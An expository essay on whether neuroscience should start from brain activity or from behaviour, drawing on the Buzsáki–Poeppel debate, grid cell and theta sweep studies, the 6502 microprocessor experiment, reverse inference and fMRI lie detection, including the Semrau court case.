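One can repeat this for every recorded neuron to see how well the description fits the whole group.

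Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter records 100 neurons in a rat's hippocampus and scores predictions of one neuron's firing from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). A prediction from the other 99 neurons scores 0.70. A prediction from the rat's position scores 0.60, an error of 0.10 relative to that first score. A prediction from whether the rat is moving scores only 0.20, an error of 0.50. Position therefore describes what goes with this neuron's firing better than movement does. If adding the smells in the maze to position raised the score to 0.68, the error would fall to 0.02, which would suggest that smell matters too.

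This measure would have helped in the dispute about theta. To use planning as a variable, researchers have to state when an animal is planning. If they say it plans whenever theta is present, they are using one neural signal to predict another, and they can't learn anything about planning from a low error.

But a low error does not determine what to call the behaviour. Suppose the rat always finds water at the east end of the maze. "At the east end" and "expecting water" then apply at the same moments, so they have the same error, and the experimenter has to move the water to distinguish them. A high error means the description leaves something out, but it does not identify the missing factor. That factor could be a memory, or breathing if it affects many neurons at once.

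The standard also depends on how many neurons are recorded. With only ten other neurons, the neural prediction might score 0.55. The error for position would then be −0.05, even though position predicts the spikes no better than before. Researchers can use the measure to check and rank descriptions of behaviour, but they have to supply the descriptions themselves.

### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

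The journal that published Buzsáki's essay asked the cognitive neuroscientist David Poeppel to respond. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) recast the dispute as a choice between asking "What is a mechanism for X?", where X is a capacity, and asking "What is Y a mechanism for?", where Y is something found in the brain.

The barn owl, for example, can locate sounds in the dark. Someone who starts from this ability asks how the owl does it. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In a part of the owl's brainstem called the nucleus laminaris, nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts. A neuron there responds most strongly when both signals arrive together, so which neurons respond most strongly depends on where the sound came from.

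Someone who starts from the brain would instead observe that the lengths of these fibres vary systematically, and ask what the arrangement is for. Poeppel and Adolfi find it hard to imagine that scientists would attempt such a specific description unless they had a capacity in mind, or other evidence that made the effort worthwhile. Their argument resembles Hatfield's, but they want evidence from behaviour and from the brain to carry equal weight, and add that behaviour may, if anything, deserve more. Poeppel had already argued in 2017, with John Krakauer and colleagues, that neuroscience needs behaviour.

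They also use sharp wave ripples, an example from Buzsáki's own research. These are bursts of activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second and occur when an animal rests, eats or sleeps. During a ripple, neurons fire in the same order as they did over several seconds when the animal ran through a maze, but much faster. Buzsáki describes the ripples as a subconscious search through past experience to predict possible futures. Poeppel and Adolfi accept that he started with a detailed physiological description, but they point out that his interpretation comes from hypotheses about memory and planning rather than from the timing of the ripples. They call this an "implementation sandwich", in which psychological assumptions come before and after the description of the neurons.

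This seems right about the interpretation, but it does not show that physiologists needed psychology to find the ripples. They could measure the bursts and the order of the spikes without any theory of memory. They needed more evidence to connect the ripples with memory, and they have some. Buzsáki notes in Scientific American that altering the ripples seriously impairs memory. That is better evidence than a resemblance between two sequences, and researchers needed memory tests to obtain it.

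Poeppel and Adolfi give other cases in which a good description of the hardware did not reveal its function, including a computer chip that Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied and the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system researchers have mapped completely. In 2012, the neuroscientist Tony Movshon judged that the worm's wiring diagram had not explained anything by itself, although it had helped people design experiments.

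But they share Buzsáki's scepticism about much of the research that links brain and behaviour, and agree that finding where something happens in the brain often passes for an explanation of it. They say it would be false to claim that his approach does not work, and object only to an idealised version in which neuroscientists use no background knowledge. They are also convinced by his view that the brain has organised patterns of activity before experience gives them a use. They defend psychology on the grounds that researchers no longer work with terms as crude as greed. To study how people understand speech, for example, psychologists divide it into units such as syllables and phonemes, for which they have evidence from many languages and from brain injuries.

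Buzsáki also softened his position in the debate on Brain Inspired. Krakauer challenged him to restate, using only neurons and circuits, a sentence from Buzsáki's own book about how people must imagine a tool before they make it. Buzsáki did not try, and replied that researchers always begin an experiment with preconceived ideas and that he wanted to use brain mechanisms to decide which of those ideas to keep. This is much weaker than asking for a vocabulary built from the brain alone, and is close to the co-evolution that Patricia Churchland recommends.

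Buzsáki and Poeppel each said that Poeppel's research on speech supported his own view. Speech reaches the ear as a continuous sound that listeners have to divide into pieces, and Poeppel and others proposed that brain rhythms divide it. Buzsáki pointed out that physiologists had discovered and studied these rhythms without thinking about language. Poeppel answered that the rhythms became useful only because people already knew that speech had to be divided. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that researchers can select a signal without a psychological category but need one to say what the signal does.

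In *Calling Names*, the editorial that accompanied the two articles, Bernard (2020) applied the question to names that Buzsáki himself uses. Researchers have observed that certain neurons fire more when an animal is in a certain place. The claim that these neurons encode the place as part of a map is a hypothesis, but the name "place cell" makes it sound like an observation. Similarly, in vision research, "disparity-selective" described an observation, while "depth-detecting" added a hypothesis. Bernard even questioned the word "oscillation", because an oscillation strictly varies around a central value, which is hard to find in these recordings before filtering. So even describing theta as a rhythm involves an assumption, though a mathematical rather than a psychological one.

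### Shapes found before behaviour

Since 2001, recording hundreds of neurons at once has become common, and some researchers now look for structure in the activity before they compare it with behaviour. Much of this research concerns the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that sends signals to the hippocampus. It contains grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. The pattern repeats in two directions, so one can picture the possible states of a group of grid cells as points on a sheet whose opposite edges are joined to form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

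Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in three rats. They treated the firing rates of a group of grid cells at each moment as a point in space, placed a ball around each point, let the balls grow until they merged, and noted which holes lasted longest. A torus is one connected piece with two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six groups had this signature while the rats explored an arena, and most kept it during sleep.

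In five of the six groups, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's position in the arena did. This comparison is close to the one Buzsáki had proposed, although Gardner and colleagues did not present it that way. But they had selected the grid cells by where in the arena each cell fired, so the analysis used a behavioural variable from the start.

Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, removed that step. They reanalysed recordings from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. An algorithm grouped cells by how closely their activity was correlated over time, without using the animal's position, and the researchers then searched the shape of each group's activity for holes. In one mouse, the activity of a group of 211 cells formed a torus both during wheel running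 and when the mouse explored an open arena, and each cell kept its location on the torus. In another recording, from a mouse running along a virtual track, the algorithm found three groups of 25, 49 and 65 cells, all with signs of a torus. A search of 118 further recordings found 17 more such groups.

This is a strong example of structure that researchers found without fitting behaviour first, though they still relied on earlier behavioural research to name it. Hermansen and colleagues say that arguably nobody would have discovered grid cells without watching animals move freely in an open space, and they identified the 17 further groups by comparing them with the torus that grid cells should produce. The shape alone would not have told them that the cells had to do with location, because two angles that describe head direction in bats also form a torus, as Gardner and colleagues mention.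 Recording and analysis methods also matter, since di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in whether the torus appears.

Without earlier research of this kind to draw on, a pattern may remain without a psychological name. In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) recorded from mice on a wheel in darkness, with no rewards. When they sorted the cells by their correlations, they saw them become active one after another in sequences that lasted from tens of seconds to minutes and often repeated. About 94 per cent of 6,231 cells took part. The researchers then compared the sequences with behaviour and found no close match. A mouse could complete 0 to 86 laps of the wheel during one sequence, and the sequences could continue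 for more than four minutes while it stood still. The researchers suggest that the sequences may help with navigation or memory, but they named them only for their form.

### Planning, tested again

Research on theta has returned to the idea of planning, now in a form that experiments can test. Within each theta cycle, place cells fire in a rapid sequence. Researchers estimate the rat's position from which cells are firing, using an algorithm called a decoder. During a cycle, the estimate starts near the rat and sweeps ahead of it. As a rat approaches a fork in a maze, successive sweeps alternate between the left and right arms, and some researchers have suggested that the rat is considering its options.

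In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025), Vollan, Gardner and colleagues reasoned that if sweeps serve planning, their direction should correlate with where the animal goes next. They recorded from 16 rats searching for food in an open arena with no fork. The sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to the left or right of the direction the rat's head was facing. In about 80 per cent of sets of three successive sweeps, the direction switched sides each time, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the order. Sweeps also extended to places the rats had never visited, and continued to alternate during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues think the sweeps sample the surrounding space.

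*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) examines what this means for the fork, first by simulating sweeps that alternate between left and right regardless of the maze's shape. A standard decoder can only return positions that the animal has visited, so when a simulated sweep went off the track to the left, the decoder placed it in the left arm. The result looked like a rat considering each arm in turn, although the simulation included no planning.

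They then analysed recordings of 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells in and next to the entorhinal cortex, all from one rat. The sweeps alternated at the fork, but also on the way back, when the task's rules fixed the correct turn, and at most corners where the rat could go only one way. At the fork, matching entorhinal activity came about 30 to 40 milliseconds before the hippocampal activity, which fits the idea that the hippocampus receives the alternation from the entorhinal cortex.

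In this study, the researchers could tell from the maze and the task, without looking at theta, whether the rat had a choice. This gave them the independent sign that the earlier debate lacked, so the recordings could count as evidence against planning. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from a single animal and other groups have found sweeps that favour goals or change with rewards. Nakano and colleagues therefore propose a maze shaped like an F, with both arms on the right of the stem. If the sweeps alternate between these two arms, a fixed switch between left and right cannot explain them. If they don't, and rats still choose as well as they do in a T-shaped maze, the rats are probably not using the sweeps to choose.

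## The microprocessor: complete recordings of a known machine

Neuroscientists studying theta record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons, and when an analysis suggests that a rat is planning, they have no blueprint of the brain to check it against. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the resulting deadlock, in which researchers can't tell whether their methods are useful without the right data, or whether their data are useful without tested methods.

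Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that people had designed and fully understood. J. W. Brown had described such a test as a thought experiment in 2014.

### The chip and the games

The MOS 6502 is a processor from 1975. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console ran on it or on a nearly identical chip. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. Jonas and Kording used a simulator based on this wiring diagram, which gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. This produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of recording.

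Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, small stores that each hold one byte. An arithmetic unit adds the numbers, and a clock signal, which switches regularly between high and low, synchronizes the parts. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this description.

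For behaviour, they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording first imitated studies of brain damage. They disabled each transistor in turn and counted a game as having failed if the chip did not draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
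|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one count is probably off by one.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the second row helps to carry out simple operations that any program may use. Donkey Kong is one such program, a list of instructions that the chip reads from memory, and the chip contains nothing made for it. It would therefore be a mistake to call something a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because disabling it stops that game and leaves the others intact.

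Suppose a transistor helps carry a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds. Breaking that transistor makes some sums come out wrong. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs such a sum before its first frame, it will be the only one that fails. An accounting program that needed the same sum would fail too.

The label also depends on which games the researchers tested. Each of the 200 transistors needed for two games would have looked specific to one game if the researchers had left out the other. They had started with a fourth game, Asteroids, but dropped it because it did not reliably produce images. If it had worked, some of the 186 might have moved to another row.

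Even "the chip needs this transistor to start the game" goes slightly beyond the result. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, which may disrupt neighbouring transistors as well as stopping it from switching.

These results should also make us careful about what we infer from brain damage. Milner and Goodale relied on opposite losses in D.F. and in patients with parietal damage to divide vision into two pathways. On the chip, some damage stops only Donkey Kong and other damage stops only Space Invaders, yet the two games don't have separate parts. Opposite losses are evidence of separate parts only if the tasks themselves separate the capacities. D.F.'s card and slot tasks differed mainly in one respect, whereas two video games differ in thousands. Jonas and Kording make a similar point and suggest that their results would have been more meaningful if the chip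 had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, treating each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing a transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some had a single preferred brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they showed was directly involved in setting brightness. They suspect that both brightness and switching changed as the game moved from one stage to the next. Calling these transistors "brightness detectors" would repeat the error Bernard warned of with "place cell", but here the design shows that the name is wrong.

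They next looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but when the researchers shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the number that switched on together no longer matched the real recording. Weak correlations can add up. If 64 units each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, their total has variance 64*v*(1 + 63*r*), so a correlation of just 0.02 makes the variance more than double what it would be if the units were independent. Recordings from neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects, which some researchers have taken as a clue to how neurons interact. Since the chip shows it too, the pattern is weak evidence about what kind of system produced it.

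Averaging the activity within regions of the chip gave signals that looked much like brain recordings, with different rhythms in different regions. Jonas and Kording regard these rhythms as by-products of the computation. One of the chip's rhythms, its clock, does have a function, but a plot of frequencies would not show which rhythms synchronise the chip's parts and which only accompany their activity. Researchers studying the theta rhythm faced the same difficulty.

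Granger causality, a method for finding which regions influence each other, did somewhat better. It tests whether adding the past of signal *X* to the past of signal *Y* improves a prediction of *Y*. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's real influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

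### Structure found without the games

Two of the analyses looked for structure first and interpreted it afterwards. In one, an algorithm sorted transistors by their connections and the distances between them. One of the resulting groups contained transistors that store a digital state, two contained mostly inverters, which turn a high signal into a low one and vice versa, and another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording were unimpressed because the chip physically has only one type of transistor. That seems too harsh, because the groups do correspond to functions. But the researchers could name the groups only because they knew the chip's design, and they had chosen to analyse the region that contains the three registers.

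The other analysis used dimension reduction, which describes the activity of many units with a few shared patterns. The researchers arranged the recordings from Space Invaders in a table *X*, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. They then searched for two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, that had no negative numbers and whose product *WH* was close to *X*. Each row of *H* is a pattern over time, and *W* gives the amount of each pattern in each transistor. They chose six patterns because the results were easiest to interpret with six. Dictionary learning, which researchers later applied to language models, also breaks activity into parts.

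To identify the patterns, they compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew from the chip's design. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

Of all the analyses of recorded activity, this one came closest to the textbook description. The algorithm used no labels, but the researchers named what it found from a list of the chip's known signals, and no neuroscientist has such a list for a brain. Without that list, they would have seen a regular alternation and had no reason to think that it kept time for the rest of the chip. Even with the right names, they found a clock and a read-write switch, but no registers and no cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

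### Computational and psychological categories

The experiment started with three behavioural categories, the games, but these were too coarse. All three games need the chip to add, store and fetch, so comparing them could not separate these operations. The experiment lacked the concepts of register, clock and instruction.

These are computational categories, classes of parts or operations defined by what they do with information. A register, for example, is anything that holds a value until a signal makes it take a new one, whether it is made of transistors, valves or gears. Psychological categories are different. Someone playing Space Invaders may find it useful to think that the aliens are trying to land, but an engineer can explain every transistor in the chip without this intentional description.

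Computational categories still depend on more than the physical record. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes "or", because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases, so an engineer has to decide how to read them.

Once someone has made that decision, though, the category is easy to check. A one-bit adder takes three binary inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and produces two outputs such that *a + b + c* = 2 × *carry* + *sum*. There are only eight combinations of inputs, so anyone can check the full truth table. An eight-bit adder has 131,072, which a simulator can still test in full. The result doesn't depend on who proposed the name or why. Nobody can write a truth table for deception, because it depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener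 can be expected to conclude.

The chip therefore supports only part of Hatfield's argument. It supports the claim that a structure's effects do not settle its function, since a transistor can affect Donkey Kong without being for Donkey Kong. It also suggests that researchers need some idea of the capacities involved, though here those ideas came from computer engineering. The experiment can't test Hatfield's claim that psychology must come first, because that claim covers only mental capacities and the chip has none.

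### The data or the methods

These results could mean that complete recordings do not contain the right description, or only that these methods failed to extract it. Jonas and Kording drew the second, narrower conclusion, writing that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches. They added that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

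Engineers do conduct such searches. They often start from a netlist, a list of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them. *Highway to HAL* (2019) explains that a flat netlist has no meaningful labels, module boundaries or hierarchy. A neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram is in roughly the same position. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of this research, divides the work into four steps: partitioning the gates into groups, identifying what each group is, recovering the algorithm, and making sense of the whole.

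In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), engineers analysed a configurable chip nicknamed Maggie. They first identified 615 gates by hand as belonging to five interfaces, the circuits through which a chip exchanges data with other devices. Interfaces follow published standards and often contain the first or last register on a path through the chip, so they gave the engineers a place to start. To find arithmetic circuits, the engineers looked for chains of gates that pass a carry from one digit to the next, then added the surrounding logic to get candidate adders and similar circuits.

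So a chip's physical structure can be enough to recover its registers and adders, at least for people who already know what registers and adders are. This counts against the pessimistic reading of Jonas and Kording's result. It does not support the strong claim that recordings are enough without prior categories, because the engineers used computational categories to search for components and to name them. They also worked mainly from wiring and already knew what each gate did, whereas most of the neuroscience methods used activity.

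In a later study of the simulated 6502, *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) learned more from the activity itself. To find which transistors affect which, they disturbed one transistor at a time and measured the average difference between another transistor's states with and without the disturbance, over half a clock cycle. If the difference was above zero, they counted the first transistor as a cause of the second. Causes were rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of Donkey Kong.

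Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to recognise causal pairs of transistors from undisturbed recordings of one half of the chip, and tested it on the other half. It clearly outperformed Granger causality and other hand-designed methods. The recordings therefore contained information that the earlier analysis missed. The training labels came from interventions and required no psychological or computational categories. But neuroscientists rarely have thousands of known causal links to train on, and a list of links between transistors still doesn't describe the chip in terms of registers.

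*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to Jonas and Kording, defines reverse engineering as producing a summary that is both faithful and economical. By this definition, the simulator is not enough, even though it reproduces everything the chip does, because a stored copy of the whole system is not economical. The definition favours describing the chip in terms of registers over listing its transistor states, though it doesn't mention registers, so in principle an algorithm could use it to look for new categories. People would still have to work out what the categories in the shortest summary were.

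### Whether better behaviour would have helped

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) blame the behaviour that was studied. They argue that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is only a fragment of activity. Even recording a complete game and using better algorithms would not have helped, they argue, because the researchers had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game: the positions, shapes and colours of the figures, the score, and the response to the joystick. The engineer could then ask how the chip meets these needs.

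They are right that the games gave the researchers little to work with, but studying the play more closely would mostly have taught them about the program. A processor with different registers and instructions could run a version of Donkey Kong that looks the same to the player. Researchers could learn more about how the 6502 works by varying the instructions it receives, for instance by having it add many pairs of numbers and then store them without adding. Jonas and Kording suggest running simple custom code of this kind, though they note that neuroscientists can't yet do the equivalent with an animal. Researchers would also need the idea of an instruction before they could design such an experiment.

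### Whether the result carries over to brains

Unlike a chip, which a few people designed, the brain evolved. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules. If it can't, the textbook description of a processor is the wrong standard for judging an explanation of the brain.

Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips requires care, but argue that many of the differences between chips and brains should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can access every part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain.

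A method can, however, depend on regularities that brains have and chips lack. Hermansen and colleagues found grid cells by grouping neurons whose activity was correlated, which worked because many grid cells take part in the same pattern. The eight bits of a register often hold unrelated values, so the same method could easily miss that they belong together. Failure on the 6502 shows that a method doesn't work on every system that processes information, and that a brain-like result doesn't prove insight. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) endorses the general idea of checking methods on a system whose workings are known. A better test of methods meant for brains might be an artificial system with more of a brain's redundancy and noise, provided its designers know how it works.

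## Reading lies from brain scans

Jonas and Kording knew that "brightness detector" was the wrong name for their transistors because they had the chip's design, but nobody has a design for the human brain. When researchers see an area become active in a scan, they often look up which mental processes earlier studies linked to it and conclude that one of those processes is occurring. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. Most imaging experiments go the other way, from a task that should engage some process to the areas that respond. Lie detection by fMRI relies on reverse inference, because the examiner sees activity that earlier studies linked to lying and concludes that the person being scanned is lying.

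### The evidence from one active area

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found reverse inferences in nearly every imaging paper, including Poldrack's own. For example, one group compared rats that were suckling pups with rats that had received cocaine. The striatum, which earlier studies had linked to reward, was more active during suckling, so the group concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

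This reasoning is not logically valid. Reward may activate the striatum, but other things may activate it too, just as a street can be wet without rain. Activity can still be evidence, though, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let *L* mean that a task engages language, and *A* that Broca's area is active. Then

*P(L | A)* = *P(A | L) P(L)* / [*P(A | L) P(L)* + *P(A | not L) P(not L)*]

Here *P(L)* is the prior probability that the task engages language, judged before anyone looks at the scan, and *P(L | A)* is the probability once the scan shows that the area is active. *P(A | L)* is how often the area is active when a task engages language, and *P(A | not L)* is how often it is active when a task doesn't.

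Poldrack estimated the last two from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area.

| Type of comparison | Area active | Area not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, a proportion of 0.191, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, a proportion of 0.0846. If the prior probability that the task engages language is 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.0846), or 0.69, once the area is found to be active. If the prior is 0.1, the same activity raises the probability to only 0.20. In both cases, the activity multiplies the odds that the task engages language by 0.191 / 0.0846, or about 2.3. This is the Bayes factor, and by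 a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

These results depend on how people had sorted the experiments. Poldrack counted a comparison as language if it had that code in the database, where working memory was listed under memory and music had its own category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 of the "not language" comparisons people silently repeated words to remember them, and that the area was active in 60 of these. Someone who thinks silent repetition is language would count all 100 as language, without changing any of the brain data. The area would then be active in 226 of 969 language comparisons and 139 of 2,253 others. The Bayes factor would rise to 3.8, which is moderate evidence by the same convention, and a prior of 0.5 would lead to a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.69.

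Poldrack considered such coarse categories the most important limitation of the analysis. He called for a cognitive ontology, a detailed and agreed list of mental processes and the relations between them. The size of the area also matters, since a cube 4 millimetres wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5 and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7.

Inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) point out that people respond more slowly both when they have to remember more items and when the pictures on a screen are smaller. It is natural to explain the first delay by the extra load on memory, but few psychologists would explain the second that way. In both cases, researchers rely on what they know about the task.

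Researchers can do better with patterns of activity across the whole brain. In one study that Poldrack and Yarkoni describe, a classifier trained only on data from other people identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. But the classifier could only choose among those eight tasks, so it would have returned one of them even if the person had been doing a ninth.

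### Lying on instruction

To train or test a lie detector, researchers need answers they already know to be lies. Most produce them by telling people to lie. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues describe several such experiments in *fMRI Lie Detection* (2014). In one of the earliest, experimenters gave each person two playing cards, told them to deny having one and admit having the other, and then showed them a series of cards in the scanner. Andrew Kozel and colleagues staged a mock crime in which people chose to "steal" either a ring or a watch and put it in a locker. In the scanner, the participants denied taking either item, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. Researchers then subtracted the activity during true answers from the activity during lies.

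Farah and colleagues combined 28 comparisons of brain activity during lying and truth-telling from 23 studies. Several areas showed greater activity during lies more often than chance would predict, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. But no area did so in all or nearly all of the studies.

Studies that pooled each person's answers reported 69 to 100 per cent accuracy in distinguishing lying from truth-telling. For single answers, two analyses of one experiment's data reached 78 and 88 per cent. In that experiment, however, participants pressed the button for a true answer much less often than the one for a lie, so the analyses may have partly detected the difference between a rare movement and a common one.

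Memory and attention are a more general problem. Someone who has stolen a ring will probably notice a picture of it more than a picture of a watch, whether or not they lie about it. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues tested this with three people who had each picked a number. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded more to the chosen number than to others, both when the people lied about it and when they just looked at the numbers without answering. Matthias Gamer and colleagues asked people to memorise a banknote and a playing card, then showed them both among other items. Nobody had to lie or tell the truth, yet areas that earlier studies had linked to lying responded more to the memorised items.

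These two experiments undermine many studies of lying, because those studies share the flaw. Lying may still have a distinctive pattern of activity, but the usual comparison can't reveal whether it does. A better algorithm won't help if the lies and the familiar items in its training data are the same.

Lying also tends to take effort, because a liar must keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one. Farah and colleagues point out that the areas in their review also respond to demands on attention and memory. But a lie need not be harder than the truth. One early study found that memorised lies produced less activity than unpractised ones in all but one of the areas it examined, and a guilty person who expects questions will probably practise. Answering honestly about a painful event may also take a lot of effort.

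Accuracy also depends on who takes the test. Kozel and colleagues' method classified 25 of 36 people correctly in a first mock crime, and they ran a second with people from this group. This time only some committed the crime, but all denied it. The method flagged everyone who had committed it and 67 per cent of those who had not. The Bayes factor of a positive result is therefore 1/0.67, or about 1.5, which is weaker than Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area. Farah and colleagues calculate that if 100 truthful people and one liar took the test, it would flag 68, including the liar, so a positive result would be right less than 1.5 per cent of the time.

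People can also defeat the test on purpose. In the study that reported 100 per cent accuracy, the figure fell to 33 per cent when people made tiny movements of their fingers and toes.

Even a test without these problems would at best detect what someone believes. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) describes an experiment by Jesse Rissman and colleagues, in which people saw faces and said whether they had seen them before. Brain activity was similar when they correctly recognised a face and when they wrongly believed they had seen it. This is only partly a drawback for a lie detector, since an honest mistake is not a lie. But a witness who is honestly mistaken could pass the test and mislead a court about what happened.

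### Cheating without instructions

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, objected that people who lie on instruction are not really being dishonest. The experimenter asked for the false answer, so nobody is deceived, and the person in the scanner doesn't have to decide whether to lie. The same objection applies to studies in which researchers tell a language model to lie.

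Greene and Paxton let people decide for themselves whether to lie. They told 35 participants that the study was about predicting the future, and that people might do this better in private and for money. Each participant predicted coin flips, winning money for a correct prediction and losing it for a wrong one. In some rounds, participants recorded their prediction before the flip. In the others, they kept it to themselves and afterwards reported whether it had been right, so they could cheat.

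In the long run, an honest person should report guessing correctly about half the time. Greene and Paxton classified 14 people as dishonest because each reported at least 69 per cent correct, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. This group averaged 84 per cent. They classified the 14 people with the lowest scores, who averaged 52 per cent, as honest and the remaining seven as ambiguous.

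When dishonest people could cheat and reported a win, part of their prefrontal cortex was more active than when they won without a chance to cheat. But the difference was stronger and more widespread when they reported a loss, meaning they could have cheated and didn't. They also took longer to make these honest reports, averaging 800 milliseconds compared with 611 for losses when they couldn't cheat. Honest people showed no such difference in brain activity or timing.

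The areas that responded most when cheaters told the truth overlap with those that respond during instructed lies, so a detector trained on instructed lies might flag a cheater's honest answers. Greene and Paxton suggest the activity may reflect resisting temptation, or deciding whether to lie, whichever way the person decides.

Their design has its own weakness, because they could not tell which reports were lies. If the dishonest group really predicted half the flips correctly, about two in five of the wins they reported were false (34 of every 84). The comparison of wins therefore mixes lies with true reports, which may be why it showed less activity.

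When researchers instruct people to lie, they know which answers are false, but they are measuring how people follow an instruction. Greene and Paxton instead measured how people behave when they could gain by lying, but they knew only who had probably lied and roughly how often. In both cases, the researchers used behaviour to sort answers or people before they interpreted any brain activity. The scans still helped to correct a reasonable expectation, that honest people have to resist temptation, because Greene and Paxton found no sign of this in the honest group.

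### United States v. Semrau

In 2006, two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling fMRI lie detection. Farah and colleagues list three failed attempts to use the results in US courts between 2010 and 2012. The best known involved Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of fraud for billing health insurance programmes at higher rates than his doctors' records supported. Semrau said he had acted in good faith and offered brain scans as evidence.

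Judge Jane Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, describes how Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, carried out the test. A display told Semrau to lie or tell the truth in answer to questions about his billing, such as whether he had used a certain code to cheat the Medicare programme. The first scan covered these codes, and Laken concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second covered separate charges for a type of medical test, and the result was "being deceptive". Laken attributed this to fatigue and repeated the second scan about two weeks later, with shorter questions and in the evening instead of the morning, and the result was "not deceptive".

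The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2012 on two grounds. The first was that expert evidence must come from reliable methods. Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory, and Semrau was 63, while the studies covered ages 18 to 50. None of those studies had repeated a scan because of an unwelcome result. The second ground was that judges may exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead than to help. Semrau's lawyer had arranged the test without telling the prosecutors, and Laken conceded that Semrau could have lied on some important questions and still passed.

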